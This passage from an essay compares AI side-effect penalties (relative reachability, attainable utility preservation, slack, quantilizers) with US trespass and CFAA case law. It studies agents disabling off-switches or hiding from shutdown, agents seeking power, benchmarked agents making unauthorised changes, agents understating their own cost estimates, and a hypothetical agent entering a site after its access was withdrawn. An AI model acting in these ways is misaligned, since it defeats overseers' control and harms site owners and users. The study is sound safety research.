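Here π is a policy, *N*<sub>π</sub>(*x*;*y*) is the number of steps from *x* to *y* under π, and 𝔼 is the average over chance events. γ<sub>r</sub> is at most 1 and makes distant states count as less reachable. If γ<sub>r</sub> is 0.99 and the best route takes three steps, *R* is about 0.97. If there is no route, *R* is 0.

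The simplest measure is 1 − *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>; *s*′<sub>t</sub>), the difficulty of getting back from the current state to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* is more finely graded, because it takes in every state that the agent could have reached:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\ R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\right)$$

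Here *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> are all the possible states. For each one, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline *s*′<sub>t</sub>, subtracts its reachability from the current state *s*<sub>t</sub>, and keeps the result only if it is a loss. The measure is the average of those losses.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If γ<sub>r</sub> is 1, a state is either reachable or not. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking the first vase, it can reach only its current state and the one with both broken. It has lost two of the four states, so *d*<sub>RR</sub> is 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it loses three states and *d*<sub>RR</sub> is 3/4, whereas the simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

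### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which the designer can pick at random. It relies on the Q-value, *Q*(*s*,*a*), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible for the goal in question. The penalty is

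$$P = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left| Q_j(s,a) - Q_j(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

where *m* is the number of auxiliary goals, *Q*<sub>j</sub> is the Q-value for goal *j*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Rewards have no natural unit, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale, *C*, which is the total that the agent could attain on these goals after doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{P}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_{j=1}^{m} Q_j(s,\varnothing)$$

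with *r* as the task reward and λ as the weight of the penalty.

One gridworld that Turner and colleagues used has a crate between the agent and its goal. The short route pushes the crate down into a corner, where it stays for good, and a longer route pushes it sideways. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals and the agent could attain 10 points on each after doing nothing, so the scale is 20. These figures are invented, but λ is 0.67, the value they used.

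| Action | First goal | Second goal | Penalty | 0.67 × penalty ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 2 | 9 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 0.30 |
| Push the crate sideways | 8 | 9 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.10 |

Reaching the goal earns 1 point. If the longer route takes two more steps, discounting by a factor of 0.996 per step reduces that point by about 0.008. This is much less than the 0.20 reduction in the penalty, so the agent takes the longer route, even if neither auxiliary goal involves crates.

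Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. An agent that hides from people who want to switch it off loses no abilities compared with being off and gains some, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on gains also discourages improvements.

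The choice between relative reachability and AUP would matter for copying of the kind alleged in *Casillas*. An agent that copied confidential files would lose no options, so relative reachability would register little or no impact. But the agent could now pursue any goal that the files helped with, and AUP would register the change if the auxiliary goals included such a goal.

Both measures describe what the agent can do, but the people who need protection are usually others. Filan raised this with Turner, saying that a broken vase matters because its owner can no longer use it. Turner replied that a person's possible actions are hard to specify, and that if people can still correct the agent and the agent can still do the right thing, there is some limit to how much they have lost. This is less reassuring for the archive's visitors, who have no control over the agents. An agent with no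 further use for the archive could crowd out other readers without affecting any of its own goals, unless its designer had given it a goal that depended on those readers being able to reach the archive.

### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested their three baselines with difficulty of return, relative reachability and attainable utility as measures. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Scores are averages over 20 runs, on a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding a penalty based on either relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline reduced the score to 0, because the agent took the sushi away. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while one with a penalty based on discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline scored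 0. In a third world, where a box could get stuck in a corner, difficulty of return failed with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests when combined with stepwise inaction.

These scores show each penalty at its best, because Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty's weight for every combination using a performance score that reflects what the designer really wants. A designer outside a toy world would not have such a score.

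Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals by default. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal square without trapping a crate, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase and not put it back. They removed one design choice at a time to see which mattered.

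| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP (stepwise, with rollouts) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
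| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability does worse here than full AUP, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it had the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The comparison is therefore better evidence about baselines than about whether to measure states or goals. The tests are also narrow, since each was built around one failure that the researchers already had in mind. Apart from the version without rollouts, all the penalised agents planned ahead with a perfect model of their world. Most surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effects.

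### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies AUP in a much larger environment, SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells, but the reward does not depend on what happens to the green patterns in its way. A game can have billions of possible states, too many to list for relative reachability.

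The side-effect score compares the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have resulted if the world had evolved without the agent. It measures how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds 4. During training, the researchers instead compared each individual action with doing nothing.

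The researchers used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to predict how much of that reward it could attain, and 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty applied. The researchers mainly compared this agent with one trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. For each task, they generally created four sets of eight game worlds and trained five agents of each kind on each set.

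| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

In two of the four tasks, the penalised agent earned more than the unpenalised one. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty was somehow helping the agent learn.

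Another agent was trained with a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the game. In two of the tasks where little else changed, this agent did less damage than the AUP agent but got less reward. Once yellow cells began to appear by themselves, it wandered about and usually got no reward. This is probably the starting-state problem again, since the cells would have changed whatever the agent did.

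The results vary more than the table suggests. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 27.8%. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but here it lowered the average reward from 30.9 to 9.6 with four goals and to 0.2 with eight. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. For the main comparison, they also tested the agents in the same worlds the agents had trained in. Still, one auxiliary goal that nobody had chosen with green cells in mind gave them some protection in all four tasks.

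### From game worlds to language models

These experiments are at least six years old, and their agents learned to act in one small environment by trial and error. AI agents that browse the web and buy things are mostly built on language models, which already have general abilities and take instructions in words. The idea of measuring deviation from a baseline has carried over to them better than the original algorithms have.

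Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes AUP one part of a design for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. The agent has five objectives in strict order: defer to people, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, keep its impact low, and only then do the task. The impact term allows for an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world:

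$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\left[u^{(i)}(S)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\left[u^{(i)}(S)\right]\right|$$

Each of *k* auxiliary goals gives a state *S* a score *u*<sup>(i)</sup> between 0 and 1. The agent's beliefs about the state are *b* before it acts and *b*′ afterwards. If the only auxiliary goal is a working off-switch, and an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 99% to 90%, the penalty is 0.09.

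Nayebi proves that an agent with large enough gaps between its priorities waits for approval, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty in a one-round game with a person who can switch it off. For longer games, the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of failure if the agent has learned each objective accurately enough. The strict order of priorities rules out the trade-off that let Krakovna's robot break eggs for an omelette, because no gain on the task can outweigh a larger impact. The one-round game also assumes that nothing changes when the agent does nothing, so at a busy archive the agent would be penalized for changes that other visitors made. Nayebi notes that the methods for measuring truthfulness and impact work on chats of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), and that agents which use tools for hours will need richer data.

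*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker models.

Researchers have also begun to measure how often language-model agents cause side effects when nobody is trying to trick them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. A program then goes through the agent's record and picks out what the study calls collateral damage:

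$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus \left(A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}\right)$$

*W*(τ) is the set of changes that the agent made during run τ, *A*<sub>explicit</sub> is the set that the user authorised, and *A*<sub>implicit</sub> covers routine bookkeeping. The backslash removes the authorised changes, so anything left is collateral damage. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole series, the other cancellations are collateral damage.

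The agents caused such damage in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of it came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of those cases they made a change first. On clear tasks, they caused damage in 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal. Damage rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer models have since overtaken both. In a smaller experiment with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut the damage by 52 to 71% but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

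The baseline here is what the user allowed, so there is no need to simulate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It is also easy to check. Three people reviewed a sample, and on the 78 changes where they had a clear majority, the majority's judgment matched the program's result 72 times. But the measure captures disobedience rather than harm. It is closer to Epstein's proposed rule for servers, under which any unauthorised contact would be actionable, than to the rule in *Hamidi*. It also ignores anything the agent only reads, so an agent could look up a million of the archive's pages and still get a perfect score of zero.

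### Whether a measure can do without values

These penalties appealed to designers partly because they might not have to specify what people care about. Lindner and colleagues argue that the size of an impact alone is a poor guide to its harm. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and takes a penalty for each kilogram of waste. One process makes a small amount of toxic waste, and another makes a larger amount of something harmless, such as oxygen. The toxic process gets the lower penalty. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the system would shut the plant down under a heavy penalty and still choose the toxic process under a light one. The same penalty would discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide at no cost, since that also changes the world.

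A designer can fix the plant example by giving toxic waste more weight, but then has to know which wastes are toxic. This brings back the general problem of listing everything that matters. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett 2019) quotes the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote in a debate on the forum LessWrong that it is hard for a measure to be independent of values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still leave the AI system able to do something useful. A measure that treats all changes alike will either block useful plans or allow catastrophic ones.

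Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a useful impact measure free of values is probably impossible, but did not think the measure had to be free of values. In Stuart Armstrong's example, which Krakovna mentioned, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, and whether that matters depends on whether the water was special to someone. People's preferences can enter through the way the designer describes states or through the weights on different options. A separate term for low impact might also be easier to inspect than a single reward function that combines everything, though Krakovna was not certain it would be easier to build.

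Turner replied that AUP needs only a little information about values. Filan asked what would stop random goals from being about the positions of individual gas molecules. Turner answered that the auxiliary goals should have the same format as the task's own reward, which will usually be about objects rather than molecules. On this view, the designer specifies what kinds of things the goals can be about, but not which outcomes are preferable. Turner had also argued, in a comment on Barnett's post, that it did not matter whether the agent's auxiliary goals included the right human one, because AUP was meant to stop the agent from gaining or losing power while it pursued its goal.

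By 2021 Turner was less hopeful about that larger purpose. Turner told AXRP that companies would feel pressure to let their systems have a little more impact than their rivals', and was inclined to think there was no clean way to stop an AI system from seeking power by adjusting what it maximises. The more modest use, keeping a robot from breaking things, still seemed reasonable to Turner.

The objection shows that a penalty can't be neutral, but neither Krakovna nor Turner really claims that it can. How much a designer has to specify depends on the setting. The SafeLife result is encouraging for worlds in which most damage also closes off options for the agent. At the archive, the designer has to specify that other people's failed requests matter, which takes one sentence, but measuring those failures is hard.

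### The comparison that courts make

Trespass to chattels implies a baseline, although courts don't use the word, because the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm. In *Hamidi*, the issue was what the six mailings had done to Intel's computers. Intel could not have won just by showing that its system was slower than a year earlier, because other traffic could have grown. A court therefore has the same reason as a designer not to use the starting state as the baseline.

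Trespass compares the outcome with the world as it was, including everyone else's behaviour, but without the defendant's conduct. This baseline is close to stepwise inaction. Trespass also resembles relative reachability in counting losses and ignoring gains, which is why the alleged copying in *Casillas* did not qualify as trespass.

A court can assess a whole course of conduct, as the California Supreme Court did with mailings spread over 21 months, while a stepwise penalty is calculated for one action at a time. If the designer rounds small differences down to zero at each step, an agent can send requests all year without registering any impact. A court also assesses harm after the delayed effects have mostly happened, and a judge can look at the server's logs. An agent has to predict those effects, so the accuracy of its penalty depends on how well it models the archive.

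When the server has spare capacity, one more agent would count as harmless under both a court's test and a stepwise penalty, even though it uses equipment that the archive pays for. eBay tried to avoid this result by claiming a share of its costs in proportion to Bidder's Edge's traffic, but the court rejected the claim. Both comparisons become less convincing when thousands of agents share the server and the burden comes from their combined use.

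## Setting the line: fixed thresholds, penalties and budgets

Once designers can measure an agent's effect, someone has to decide how large an effect is too large. The CFAA's $5,000 minimum is a fixed threshold. An impact penalty has no threshold and reduces the agent's reward for every unit of effect. Other designs give the agent a budget that limits the harm it does, the performance it gives up to avoid harm, or how far it departs from ordinary behaviour.

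### The CFAA's $5,000 minimum

A plaintiff can bring a civil claim under the CFAA only if the violation involves one of five listed factors. In disputes about crawlers, the relevant factor is usually "loss to 1 or more persons during any 1-year period" totalling at least $5,000. In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (2025), a federal district judge in Delaware set out the statute's definition of loss, which begins with "any reasonable cost to any victim". It includes the cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, as well as lost revenue and similar costs from an interruption of service.

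Staff time spent on blocking, which the majority in *Hamidi* refused to treat as harm, can therefore count. If the archive pays its staff $50 an hour, 100 hours spent tracing an intruder and shutting it out would reach the minimum. But the intruder must also have lacked authorisation. In the Ryanair case, the judge held that anyone may visit the airline's public pages, so only the payment page, which was behind a login, could support a claim. An archive open to everyone would probably have no such claim, however much the agents cost it.

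In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and only his motive was improper. As part of its reasoning, the Court noted that the definitions of damage and loss in the Act's civil remedies focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and are a poor fit for the misuse of information that someone was allowed to see.

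Lower courts disagree about whether this passage limits what a victim can claim. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has read it as requiring technological harm. The Tenth Circuit rejected that reading in *Moxie Pest Control (Utah), LLC v. Nielsen* (2026). An executive at a rival firm had allegedly paid someone to join Moxie and hand over a login to its sales records. Moxie alleged no harm to its system, but said it had spent more than $5,000 finding out who had got in, how, and how far. The court held that these costs counted as loss. The cost of investigating how the rival had used the records would not have counted, because that was a business harm.

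The legal commentator Kieran McCarthy objects in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm* that the court's reading makes the definition of loss circular, since a company can turn harmless access into a loss by paying someone to investigate it. With a lawyer and a security contractor, McCarthy writes, a plaintiff can reach $5,000 "by lunchtime". In a New Jersey case from March 2026, 25 hours of the plaintiff's own time were enough, which implies a rate of at least $200 an hour. The majority in *Hamidi* also worried about circularity. The Tenth Circuit's reading fits the wording better, because Congress listed the cost of responding by name, but it relies mainly on the word "reasonable" to keep trivial cases out. McCarthy expected the Ninth Circuit to return to the issue in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, but according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), that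 court decided the appeal on another ground and did not reach the $5,000 requirement.

### Ryanair v. Booking.com

Ryanair sued several online travel agents, alleging that they or their suppliers used bots to take data from its website and sell its flights. Only Booking.com was still a defendant when the trial ended in July 2024. The jury found for Ryanair and set its economic harm at $5,000. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, attributes this figure to a confusing jury instruction, since real costs would be very unlikely to total exactly $5,000. In January 2025 the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved the required minimum loss.

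Ryanair had claimed about $177,000 for the year from March 2022, in four parts.

| Cost | Claimed | Allowed | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online identity checks | $9,912 | $0 | Ryanair charged customers for them |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | $0 | No evidence of how much time went on false customer details |
| Running the bot-blocking program | $5,362 | $2,458 | Figures covered only half the year |
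| Fees for the booking database | $49,234 | $0 | The fee was the same however a customer booked |

The only cost that survived was that of running Shield, Ryanair's program for blocking bots. Ryanair's witness had figures for the last 184 days of the year, when the servers cost about $109,720. Roughly 80% of that was for protecting the payment page, and Booking.com had made 2.8% of the travel agents' bookings, so its share was

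$$\$109{,}720 \times 0.8 \times 0.028 \approx \$2{,}458$$

Ryanair wanted to estimate the missing months from its later costs. The judge refused, because Booking.com's sales had been rising and costs rose with activity. Booking.com calculated that even with such an estimate the total would be $4,886, which is $114 short of the $5,000 threshold, and the judge thought that figure slightly too high. Better customer service records would have helped more. Ryanair could have reached $5,000 without the estimate by proving that about 2.3% of the $112,000 went on problems caused by false email addresses and card details.

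A threshold for each defendant can also miss an aggregate burden, as it did in this case. Protecting the payment page cost nearly $88,000 in those 184 days, more than 17 times the minimum, and Ryanair's witness said over 99% of the purchases Shield blocked came from travel agents' bots. But Booking.com's share of the cost was too small to support a claim. The judge accepted a share based on the number of bookings, although the court in the eBay case had rejected a similar method for dividing the cost of servers.

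The claim failed because of the shortfall, even though the judge thought the jury could reasonably find damage. False customer details had made Ryanair's data less usable, which is a technological harm. The case then went to the Third Circuit, where the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) warned of the consequences for data journalists. The appeal appears undecided.

### A crash without intent

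A loss far above the CFAA minimum may still not be enough. Resultly, a start-up that showed shoppers products from hundreds of retailers, began crawling the website of the shopping channel QVC in May 2014. On two days that month, QVC's servers became overloaded and customers could not use the site. QVC estimated that it had lost $2 million in sales, 400 times the minimum. It alleged that Resultly had sent up to 36,000 requests a minute, though Resultly's founder said the maximum was probably between 10,000 and 20,000.

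In *QVC, Inc. v. Resultly, LLC* (2015), Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused a preliminary injunction. QVC had relied on a part of the CFAA that requires the defendant to cause damage intentionally, and Beetlestone held that recklessness was not enough. Resultly earned commission when its users bought things from QVC, so it had good reason to want the site to work. It had also stopped crawling as soon as QVC complained.

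Two other parts of the CFAA require less. Someone who enters a computer without authorisation can be liable for damage caused recklessly, or for any damage that comes with loss. Congress treated outsiders more strictly than people with permission because the intrusion itself was already a deliberate wrong. *QVC, Inc. v. Resultly, LLC* (Beetlestone, 2016) records that QVC later added claims of this kind and alleged that the crawler had at one point produced about 30% of QVC's worldwide traffic. LexPlug's summary of the case reports that the judge dismissed the claims that required intent but accepted that the crawling could be unauthorised, because Resultly had agreed to terms that implicitly prohibited it.

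A designer has little reason to copy the intent requirement. A side effect is something the task did not call for, so a limit that covered only intended damage would exclude almost every side effect. The requirement makes more sense in a statute that also creates crimes, where it protects people from prosecution for accidents.

Beetlestone also gave weight to QVC's failure to set a crawl delay. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to wait a certain time between requests, and Resultly's program obeyed such instructions. With no delay set, it sent each new request as soon as it had an answer to the last. A crawl delay is a sensible way to restrain one fast crawler, but it would not help the archive. Resultly's founder sometimes recommended delays of ten to twenty seconds. The archive's agents already wait 100 seconds, so all 5,000 could obey the file and still overload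 the server.

### How heavy a penalty should be

Instead of setting a cut-off, a penalty lowers the agent's score according to its impact. The vase and omelette examples showed that a penalty can be too small or too large, and the crate example for attainable utility preservation shows how wide the range in between can be. Pushing the crate into the corner gave a scaled penalty of 0.45, and pushing it sideways gave 0.15, before multiplying by the weight λ. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and the careful route reduced that by 0.008. If the penalty applies only to the push itself, the agent's scores are as follows.

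| Weight λ | Corner | Sideways | Do nothing | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0 | Traps the crate |
| 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0 | Takes the careful route |
| 10 | −3.5 | −0.51 | 0 | Stays idle |

The careful route beats the corner when the extra penalty for trapping the crate, 0.30λ, is more than the 0.008 lost through delay. It beats doing nothing when its own penalty, 0.15λ, is less than the 0.992 it earns. The weight must therefore satisfy

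$$\frac{0.008}{0.30} < \lambda < \frac{0.992}{0.15}$$

or roughly 0.027 < λ < 6.6. The designer has a lot of room for error here, because being careful costs the agent so little.

Sometimes no weight makes the agent take the careful route. Suppose this route is so slow that the reward falls to 0.1. The agent will prefer it to trapping the crate only if the weight λ is above 3, but will prefer it to doing nothing only if λ is below about 0.67. As the designer raises λ, the agent switches directly from trapping the crate to doing nothing. An agent that does many kinds of task also needs either one weight that suits all of them or a separate weight for each.

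Part of the difficulty is that a task is hard to balance against its side effects when the two have different units, as Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) note in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A court avoids this problem by converting what it can into dollars and excluding the rest.

### Slack: a budget for caution

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, with Ece Kamar, developed an alternative that ranks the agent's objectives instead of setting a penalty for harm. The agent's first priority is the task and its second is to minimise side effects, an arrangement called lexicographic ordering. Under a strict ordering, side effects would matter only when two plans were equally good for the task. The designer therefore allows some *slack*, which is a limit on how much expected task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects.

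Their example of a side effect is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. If the slack is five minutes of travel time, the car finds every plan that takes at most five minutes longer than the fastest, then chooses the one that splashes people least. It still completes the trip if every road has puddles.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give the rule for applying slack one step at a time. Let *Q*(*s*,*a*) be the task reward that the agent can expect after action *a* in state *s*, δ the slack and γ the discount factor. The agent may take any action that satisfies

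$$\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

The factor 1 − γ divides the slack over the agent's whole future. If the agent gives up the full amount at every step, its total discounted loss is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\delta\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \delta$$

With a slack of 10 points and γ at 0.99, the agent can give up 0.1 points at each step.

Slack limits how much task performance the agent can give up, but it doesn't limit the harm. If every plan within the slack floods a basement, the agent chooses the one that floods it least. For this reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where safety is critical. Nayebi's design for corrigible agents instead ranks low impact above the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues would set the trade-off by asking how much harm the user will tolerate. At the archive, though, the user benefits from a faster agent while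 other readers suffer the delays, so the user will tend to choose too little slack.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also use a tolerance, but theirs applies to harm. They consider robots that cause no problem alone but together can block a corridor people need. A central monitor calculates a penalty for the robots' joint behaviour and assigns each robot a share only if the total exceeds the tolerance. If the tolerance is 10, the monitor assigns no penalties for a total of 9.9, but divides the whole 10.1 among the robots if the total is 10.1. This cutoff is as abrupt as the CFAA minimum, but it applies to the group's total. In their experiments, Rustagi and Saisubramanian set the tolerance to zero, so any joint side effect led to penalties.

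### Quantilizers: a budget for unusual behaviour

Jessica Taylor proposed another kind of limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer draws its plans from a *base policy* that the designer considers reasonably safe, such as a model of how people do the task. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. If *q* is 0.1 and the base policy models people, it picks from the best tenth of the plans a person might produce. An ordinary maximiser looks for the plan with the highest score, which may be one that no person would ever try.

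This limits the expected cost even if nobody can say what the cost is. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the base policy chooses plan *a*. The quantilizer drops the plans outside the top fraction and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Since the top fraction has total probability *q*, the scaling factor is 1/*q*. No plan's new probability, *p*<sub>q</sub>(*a*), can therefore be more than *p*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

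$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c] = \sum_a p_q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c]$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy. If people doing the task cause $20 of damage on average, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 causes at most $200 on average. The average reaches $200 only if all the damage comes from the highest-scoring tenth of plans. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee for every possible cost function achieves a higher expected score. This is because the guarantee prevents the agent from making any plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base policy, and a quantilizer raises the highest-scoring plans to that limit.

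The guarantee weakens if the agent applies the method separately to each step. A sequence of three choices, each with *q* at 0.1, can be up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy, so the designer should apply the method to whole plans. The guarantee also depends on the setting in which the designer measured the base policy. One person browsing the archive does no harm to other readers, so the bound on harm from an agent imitating that person, ten times the original harm, is also zero. But if 5,000 such agents arrive, ten requests fail every second. For the bound to cover that case, the designer would have to measure the base policy's harm with a crowd of agents present.

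### One case under all three limits

Suppose the archive keeps some papers behind a login and has withdrawn a user's permission to enter. The user's agent gets in anyway and spends a year collecting papers. The agent could work in three ways, which differ in their value to the user and their cost to the archive in servers and staff time. Assume all of this cost counts as loss and the archive sues whenever it has a claim.

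| Method | Worth to the user | Cost to the archive | Worth after CFAA damages | Worth after a penalty of $1 per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $6,000 | $5,100 | $900 | $900 |
| Slower | $5,700 | $4,900 | $5,700 | $800 |
| Overnight | $5,600 | $1,000 | $5,600 | $4,600 |

Under the CFAA, the difference between $4,900 and $5,100 of loss is decisive for liability. A court that finds $5,100 of loss can award all of it, not just the amount above the minimum. An agent that looks only at liability will choose the slower method and then have no reason to switch to the overnight method, which would save the archive another $3,900 while reducing the user's benefit by only $100.

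With a penalty of $1 per dollar, the extra $200 of cost adds only $200 to the penalty, and the agent chooses the overnight method. At 5 cents per dollar, it would go back to the fast method, which would be worth $5,745 after the penalty, compared with $5,550 for the overnight one. At $6 per dollar, even the overnight method would have a negative value, so the agent would not collect any papers.

With slack, the CFAA's $5,000 minimum has no special importance. If the slack is less than $300, only the fast method is good enough for the task, and the archive bears a cost of $5,100. At $300 the agent can use the slower method, and the cost falls to $4,900. At $400 the agent can use the overnight method. A small change in the slack therefore matters much more to the archive than whether the agent crosses the minimum.

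A direct $5,000 harm budget, of the kind Amodei and colleagues suggested, would rule out the fast method but still let the agent choose the slower one, since it gains nothing by leaving part of the budget unused. Unlike the CFAA, a budget can stop the agent partway. If the agent used the fast method and its costs built up evenly, it would have to stop after about 98% of the work.

Suppose the agent is a quantilizer, and that 2% of the archive's human users choose the fast method, 8% the slower one and 90% the overnight one. Their choices cost the archive $1,394 on average. If *q* is 0.1, the agent always picks one of the two expensive methods. Its expected cost is $4,940, well below the guaranteed maximum of $13,940, but there is a one in five chance that the actual cost is $5,100. If *q* is 0.5, the agent usually works overnight and the expected cost falls to $1,788. A designer who needs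 to limit the actual cost as well as the expected cost would have to add a separate ceiling.

### Who has to prove the harm

In a CFAA suit, the plaintiff must prove that the loss was more likely than not at least $5,000. Costs that the plaintiff can't trace to the defendant don't count, which is why Ryanair's $112,000 was reduced to zero. A penalty, by contrast, usually depends on expected effects. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an agent caused $10,000 of loss and a 60% chance that it caused none. A court would award nothing, but a penalty of $1 per dollar of expected loss would be $4,000.

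However, nobody checks the $4,000 figure unless the designer arranges a check. The archive can show its logs to a judge, but the agent may have only its own model of the archive. In the slack method, the agent starts out knowing nothing about side effects and learns about them from feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback is expensive to collect and can be late or biased. If the archive's complaints never reach the designer, the agent will treat its effect on the archive as zero. With a quantilizer, the designer has to show that the base policy is safe on average but doesn't need to estimate the cost of each plan.

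### How people and agents can game each limit

Anyone who knows where a fixed threshold lies can stay just under it. The CFAA limits this by counting loss over any one-year period. An agent that causes $4,900 of loss in December and another $4,900 the following January has caused $9,800 within one year, despite the change in calendar year. Plaintiffs can also manipulate the threshold by paying for a longer investigation.

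Penalties and slack can both fail when the scale of the estimated benefits changes. If the user in the archive case overstates every benefit twentyfold, the fast method appears to be worth $120,000 and the overnight one $112,000. A slack of $400 then no longer allows the overnight method, and a penalty of $1 per dollar no longer makes the agent choose it. Letting the agent supply its own cost estimates adds another risk, because training may reward it for estimating low.

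A quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans, so exaggerating every benefit by the same factor does not affect it. But a user can weaken its guarantee by running it repeatedly and keeping the highest-scoring plan. With *q* at 0.1, keeping the best of ten runs raises the limit on expected harm from 10 times the base policy's to 100 times. The designer would have to limit the number of runs as well as set *q*.

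## Deciding whose actions are added together: the courts' answers

Every threshold, penalty or budget applies to a total, so somebody has to decide whose actions count toward it. At the archive, 5,000 agents together do harm that one alone would not. Judges in trespass cases have sometimes counted people who had not yet acted. In CFAA cases, they have disagreed about which of a single defendant's acts to add together. In nuisance cases, which concern interference with the use of land, courts were letting plaintiffs sue groups of unconnected polluters more than a century ago.

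### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

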